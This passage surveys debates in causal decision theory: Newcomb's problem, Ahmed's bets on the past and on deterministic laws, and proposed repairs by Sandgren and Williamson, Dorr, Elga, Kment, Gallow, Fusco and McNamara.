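A threshold rule lets her exclude an outcome when she is confident enough that it would break the laws. If the threshold is 98%, she lowers her hand. But it is hard to say why the threshold should be 98%. Sandgren and Williamson suggest that it may be vague. They accept that, in Newcomb's problem, there may then be no definite answer about whether to take both boxes if you are 98% confident that winning the larger prize by doing so would break the laws.

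The remaining rule is that she should strike out whatever she knows would breach the laws. It draws on Brian Weatherson's view that what you know determines what you may leave out of a decision table. The rule's advice depends on whether someone who is 99% confident of a theory of physics can know it is true, and philosophers disagree about that as well.

### Both boxes, every time?

Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, starts from the challenge that predetermined choices pose for CDT: some combinations of act and state are impossible and have no obvious value, but the reasoning behind taking both boxes seems to give them positive weight. A causal decision theorist can respond in three ways, and each has a cost:

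- Like Joyce, she can deliberate as if nothing has determined her act, even when her evidence suggests that something has.
- She can let the impossible combinations count, and use counterfactuals to give them values. This is ordinary CDT, and it tells Alice to raise her hand.
- Like Sandgren and Williamson, she can give them no weight. But then she puts at risk the reasoning that supports taking both boxes however likely it is that the past has fixed her choice.

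Solomon grants that SDT does well at avoiding Ahmed's counterexamples and at allowing people to make real choices in a deterministic world, but questions whether it still recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

SDT might fail to recommend taking both boxes. Suppose you are certain of determinism, and the predictor is 99% reliable whichever choice the past has determined. If your states specify what the past has determined as well as what is in the box, you will rule out half the combinations of act and state, because in those you don't do what the past determined. You will then value the two acts exactly as EDT does, and take one box.

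Sandgren and Williamson can answer that these states contain too much detail. In Newcomb's problem you care only about money, so the dependency hypotheses should be "the million is there" and "the million is not there". They give a similar answer to a 2015 argument of Ahmed's, which treats a 99% reliable predictor as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. They say that "the predictor is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, so SDT cannot use it.

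But this makes the advice depend on very small preferences. Suppose you also care, to the value of one cent, whether the past and the actual laws determine that you take both boxes. The states in your decision problem must now specify what the past has determined, and SDT switches to recommending one box. Sandgren and Williamson asked Joyce why caring about such things should affect whether you have a decision to make, and he could similarly ask them why a preference worth one cent should be a reason to give up $1,000.

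Using the less detailed states also causes a problem in one of Kment's cases. A coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. If Alice raises her hand, she wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, so she knows that P is false if she raises her hand, which gives her a 40% chance of winning, compared with 60% if she lowers it.

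Kment argues that SDT nevertheless recommends that Alice raise her hand. Winning and losing are both compatible with the laws whichever act she performs, so he finds nothing to strike out. Striking out whole dependency hypotheses does not help, because if her credence in P is one half, raising her hand is then worth about $0.57 and lowering it about $0.43. SDT gives the right answer if the states specify both P and the result of the toss, but Alice cares only about the dollar, not how she wins it. A rule that allowed these more detailed states anyway would also allow them in Newcomb's problem, where they favour taking one box.

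## The bet on the laws, and whether one theory can handle both bets

SDT does not help with Ahmed's companion case, from *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), because the agent has no idea which of her acts would break the laws. She is confident of L, the proposition that a particular deterministic system of laws is true. She must either endorse L or deny it, and she cares only about being right. In Williamson and Sandgren's version, from *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), she is a scientist who has written a paper full of evidence for L and has only the conclusion left to write.

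| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

Surely she should endorse L. If her credence in L is 0.95 and her choice is no evidence for or against L, then under EDT the expected value of endorsing L is 0.95 and that of denying it is 0.05.

### Why CDT favours denial

Suppose L is true and she is going to endorse it, so she will be right. The past and L together determine that she endorses L, so the closest world where she denies it has the same past and a small miracle that violates L. L is false in that world, so if she had denied L, she would also have been right.

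Now suppose L is true and she is going to deny it, so she will be wrong. If she were to endorse L instead, that would require a miracle, so L would be false and she would still be wrong.

For example, suppose her credence in L is 0.95, her credence that she will endorse it is 0.9, and the two are independent. Suppose also that if L is false, it would still be false whatever she did.

| Actual situation | Credence | Would endorsing be right? | Would denying be right? |
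|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.855 | Yes | Yes |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.095 | No | No |
| L is false | 0.05 | No | Yes |

Endorse: 0.855

Deny: 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905

Denying L has the higher value by 0.05, which is her credence that L is false. A change in her confidence that she will endorse L shifts both values equally. If she were only 10% confident, endorsing L would have a value of 0.095 and denying it 0.145. More evidence for L narrows the gap but never reverses it, and if she were certain of L the two acts would tie.

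The assumption that L would stay false if she endorsed it makes denial strictly better. Without it, there could be a situation in which L is false and she denies it, but L would have been true if she had endorsed it. Either choice would be right in that situation. More generally, Ahmed argues that denying would be right whenever endorsing would be, so CDT at least permits denial.

This case is harder to dismiss than the bet on the past. The agent need not be certain of determinism or care about the state of the universe millions of years ago, and scientists do want to be right about the laws. Elga, who sees some appeal in the dominant act in the bet on the past, thinks it is obvious that the agent should endorse L.

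### Holding the laws fixed

Williamson and Sandgren notice that Lewis's formula would give the right answer if "L is true" and "L is false" could serve as the dependency hypotheses. Endorsing would then be worth 0.95 and denying 0.05. Lewis's account of counterfactuals prevents this, because it implies that L would be false if she acted differently. Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to solve this problem.

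One option is to allow impossible worlds into the account of counterfactuals, as Daniel Nolan has proposed. The closest world where the agent denies L may then be an impossible one, which has our past and our laws even though they rule out her denial. If L is true, it is still true in that world, so her denial is wrong there.

Anyone who takes this route has to say which impossible worlds are close. In some of them the agent both endorses and denies L. If those were the closest, she could still be right about L while denying it. Williamson and Sandgren therefore require that a world is less close the more impossibilities it contains. They also have to give up the ordinary principle that if certain things would have been true, whatever they entail would have been true too. On their view, if she had denied L, the past and the laws would have been the same. Together these entail that she endorsed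 L, but Williamson and Sandgren cannot conclude that she would have endorsed L if she had denied it.

Their other repair uses only possible worlds and reinterprets the bet. Scientists who argue about the laws want to know about this world, not the world they would be in if they acted differently. So we should read the agent as betting that the actual world, rigidly designated, obeys L. If it does, it would still be true that this world obeys L had she denied L, even though she would then have been in a world where L is false.

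This reading also has problems. Whether a particular world obeys L does not vary from world to world, so the proposition is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Some accounts of probability would then require her to give it a credence of 1 or 0, so this reading means rejecting those accounts. Someone could also insist that the bet is on plain L. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this is not a genuine decision, because they require that a true dependency hypothesis would still be true however you acted, and the bet on plain L violates this. If L is true and she endorses it, then either answer would be right, but if she had denied it, it might no longer be true that endorsing it would be right. On their view, CDT gives no advice about the bet on plain L, whereas with impossible worlds it advises her to endorse L on both readings.

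Ahmed also needed rigid wording to make CDT recommend raising the hand in the bet on the past, and this wording creates a new problem of the same kind. Suppose a bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually do not. If you are 5% confident that you will take it, CDT values it at 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10 = $94.50, although nobody who takes it can win.

Williamson and Sandgren accept that such cases refute standard CDT, and they combine either repair with SDT. They give an example where the agent needs both. A physicist friend tells her that L, if true, determines that she will not endorse it. Her credence in L has not changed, so repaired CDT still recommends endorsing L, though she would certainly be wrong. SDT excludes the outcome in which she endorses L and is right, and recommends denying L.

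### Letting the past vary

Cian Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) rejects Lewis's miracles. On his account, the closest worlds where you act differently obey our laws perfectly and look like our world on a large scale, but differ from it in microscopic detail throughout the past.

One of his examples, which McNamara quotes, shows why someone might prefer this. Frank has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic. Lewis's account has the absurd-sounding consequence that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his whole career would have been a mistake.

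Dorr's account solves the bet on the laws immediately, since whether L is true would have been the same whatever the agent did. It also favours lowering the hand in Ahmed's other bet. The drawback is that it implies that if you had dropped a cup just now, the distant past would have been different. Dorr replies that the differences would be tiny and concern facts, such as the exact arrangement of atoms, that hardly anyone investigates.

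Williamson and Sandgren answer with a case called "Betting on History". A scientist is certain of determinism and has overwhelming evidence that the universe was once in a particular state. She must endorse or deny the claim that it was, and again she should endorse it. But on Dorr's account, if the claim is true, it would have been false had she acted differently. The argument for denying L now also applies to this claim about history, so CDT permits her to bet against something she is almost certain of.

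The scientist's claim would have to describe the universe in more detail than anyone could gather evidence for. Williamson and Sandgren do not think this matters, since causal decision theorists already expect their theory to handle Newcomb's problem. Kment has another counterexample that avoids this difficulty. He keeps the payoffs of the bet on the past and swaps which part of P is rigid. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, together with the state of the *actual* world yesterday, entail that Alice lowers her hand. Dorr's account holds the laws fixed, so Alice's choice makes no difference to whether this proposition is true. Raising her hand is again $9 better whatever her credence in the proposition, and she is again certain to lose a dollar by doing it.

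### Elga's proof

Each account considered so far has trouble with at least one of the bets, but a supporter of CDT could hope for a version that avoids such trouble. Elga proves that no theory can do so if it evaluates acts with a single supposition function, a rule that turns your actual credences into the ones you use when you suppose that you perform an act. The resulting credences must obey the laws of probability and give the act itself a credence of 1. Theories of this kind include EDT and the versions of CDT due to Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce.

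Elga uses two decisions with the same acts and credences. One is the bet on the laws, where you endorse L by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. Your credence in L is above one half. The other is "Newcomb on the past", his variant of the bet on the past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with L, entails that you raise your hand. H concerns only that state, so it can be true even if L is false. The truth of H is worth M to you, and keeping your hand down is worth a smaller amount, T.

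| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

Keeping your hand down dominates. Elga asks whether one supposition function can recommend this and also recommend endorsing L. These are the credences it assigns when you suppose each act:

| | H and L | H and not-L | not-H and L | not-H and not-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
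| Suppose you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros are there because no possible world fits those descriptions. If H and L are both true, you raise your hand. If L is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have led to your raising it, so H is true.

In the bet on the laws, raising your hand is right if L is true, which has credence a. Keeping it down is right if L is false, which has credence d + f. To recommend endorsing L, the theory needs:

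a > d + f

In Newcomb on the past, raising your hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth Md + T, because d, e and f add up to 1. To recommend the dominant act, the theory needs M(a + b) < Md + T, or:

a + b − d < T/M

Keeping your hand down dominates however small T is compared with M, so this must hold even when T/M is as close to zero as you like. Therefore a + b − d cannot be positive, which means:

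a ≤ d − b

Together the two requirements give d + f < d − b, and so b + f < 0. But b and f are probabilities, so neither can be negative.

Both main theories fail on the numbers from the worked example. EDT has a = 0.95 and d at most 0.05. It endorses L but recommends raising the hand in Newcomb on the past if T is small enough. CDT with miracles has a = 0.855 and d at least 0.855, so it recommends the dominant act but denies L.

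Elga adds a shorter result that may explain the trouble. Causal decision theorists want to hold fixed whatever they cannot influence, which includes both H and L. Holding H fixed requires a + b = d, and holding L fixed requires that a and e both equal your credence in L. Since d + e + f = 1, it follows that 2a + b + f = 1, so a is at most one half. You therefore cannot hold both H and L fixed if you think L is more likely than not.

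Someone who accepts the proof can deny that you must always endorse L, deny that you must always take the dominant act, or give up the single supposition function. Elga finds all three options unattractive and does not choose among them. Dorr's account of counterfactuals supports the second option, because it implies that H would have been different if you had acted differently. Allowing impossible worlds avoids the proof. You can then suppose that you keep your hand down although H and L are both true, so the probabilities that the proof sets to zero no longer have to be zero.

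### Ways around the proof

Kment keeps a single supposition function and gives up both verdicts in some cases. He starts from the facts that are not causal consequences of your decision, such as the past and the laws, which he calls the unaffected facts. To evaluate an act, you assume that the unaffected facts leave it possible and ask how well it would turn out given those facts.

In the worked example, suppose that if L is false, the true laws leave both acts open. When the agent evaluates endorsing L, she sets aside the possibility that L is true and determines that she denies it. Endorsing is then worth 0.855 / 0.905, or about 0.94. Denying is worth 0.05 / 0.145, or about 0.34, so she endorses L.

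However, the rule does not always favour the more likely theory. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 that L is true and determines that she denies it, 0.1 that L is true and determines that she endorses it, and 0.3 that L is false and both acts are open. Endorsing is worth 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and denying is worth 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33. Kment therefore says she should deny L, even though she is 70% confident that it is true.

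This conflicts with Ahmed's principle that if two bets have the same stakes and you can influence neither proposition, you should bet on the more likely one. Kment argues against the principle by changing the stakes in the bet on the past. Alice now bets on P by raising her hand and against P by lowering it, for equal prizes. If she thinks P is more likely than not, the principle implies that she should raise her hand, but raising it guarantees that she loses.

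That is a good reason to doubt the principle, but Kment's theory has a more serious drawback for causal decision theorists. If you are certain that the unaffected facts determine what you do, it assigns your acts the same values as EDT. A convinced determinist who followed the theory would therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor were only 99% reliable.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, wants to hold both the past and the laws fixed. He shows what goes wrong otherwise with a bet for someone who is certain that there will be no miracles:

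| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

If you take bet a, you get $10, but on Lewis's account you would have got $11 from bet b, because taking bet b would have required a miracle. If you take bet b, you get $1 and would have got nothing from bet a. CDT therefore recommends bet b, though everyone who takes it gets $9 less than those who take bet a. A parallel bet on the initial conditions of the universe raises the same problem for Dorr's account.

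Gallow offers a theory of counterfactuals on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different, so CDT recommends bet a both times. To get this result while allowing that anything depends on your choice, he has to deny, as defenders of impossible worlds do, that what would have been true if you had acted differently must include everything that follows from it. Schwarz had asked in 2014 how to calculate the value of an act if its consequences do not combine in the usual way. The question is most pressing for bets that depend on the past and the laws together. Holding the past fixed also does not, on its own, remove the reason for raising the hand in Ahmed's original bet.

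In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) questions whether your credences must be the same in Elga's two decisions. When you learn what prizes are on offer, you may become more confident that you will do one thing rather than another, and this changes your credence in anything your act is evidence for.

Fusco illustrates this with a man in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw him staying, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw him going. If he is 75% confident that she foresaw him staying, then staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so he has reason to stay. In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she foresaw him staying, and $5 awaits him in Secaucus whatever she foresaw, so going is better either way. He can start both problems with the same credences and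 choose differently, because his credences in the two problems will differ by the time he acts. Fusco argues that Elga's agent can likewise endorse L in one problem and keep her hand down in the other. If the agent faced both at once, the payoffs would add up to a new problem, in which keeping her hand down need not dominate.

This shows a gap between Elga's proof and the conclusion that CDT must fail, but a shift in credence does not make endorsing L the better act. If the agent in the worked example becomes certain that she will endorse L, and we hold the past fixed, endorsing is worth 0.95 and denying is worth 1. In general, holding H fixed makes a + b equal to d, so a cannot exceed d + f, whatever her credences are. Fusco stays neutral on whether the past or the laws would have been different, but her agent needs a reason to hold the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other.

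McNamara tries to supply that reason by giving up the single supposition function. He argues that what we hold fixed in a counterfactual depends on which question matters in the context. If you decline a bet on a coin already in the air, and it lands heads, it seems true that you would have won by betting on heads. We hold the result fixed because we are asking how the coin landed, and your decision whether to bet had no influence on that.

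The relevant question in a decision is one whose answers you cannot influence. Each answer must be compatible with each act available to you, and must settle how each act would turn out. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so the value of endorsing equals your credence in L. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, so you take both boxes.

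The bet on the past raises two such questions. One is whether the past was of the kind that, given L, leads Alice to lower her hand. The other begins with whether L is true, since if it is, she wins a dollar by lowering her hand and loses one by raising it. She cannot hold the answers to both fixed, because together they would rule out one of her acts. McNamara proposes that she should then hold neither fixed, and he shows that his theory, like EDT, then recommends lowering her hand. He concludes that the dominance argument works in Newcomb's problem but not here, because here it depends on asking only one of the two questions.

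It is less clear that Newcomb's problem always raises only one question. Suppose you believe that L, if true, guarantees that the predictor is right. You cannot influence whether L is true, L is compatible with both your acts, and if L is true, taking one box gets you $1,000,000 and taking both gets you $1,000. Whether L is true therefore seems to meet McNamara's conditions for a relevant question here as well, and if it does, his theory would recommend taking one box.
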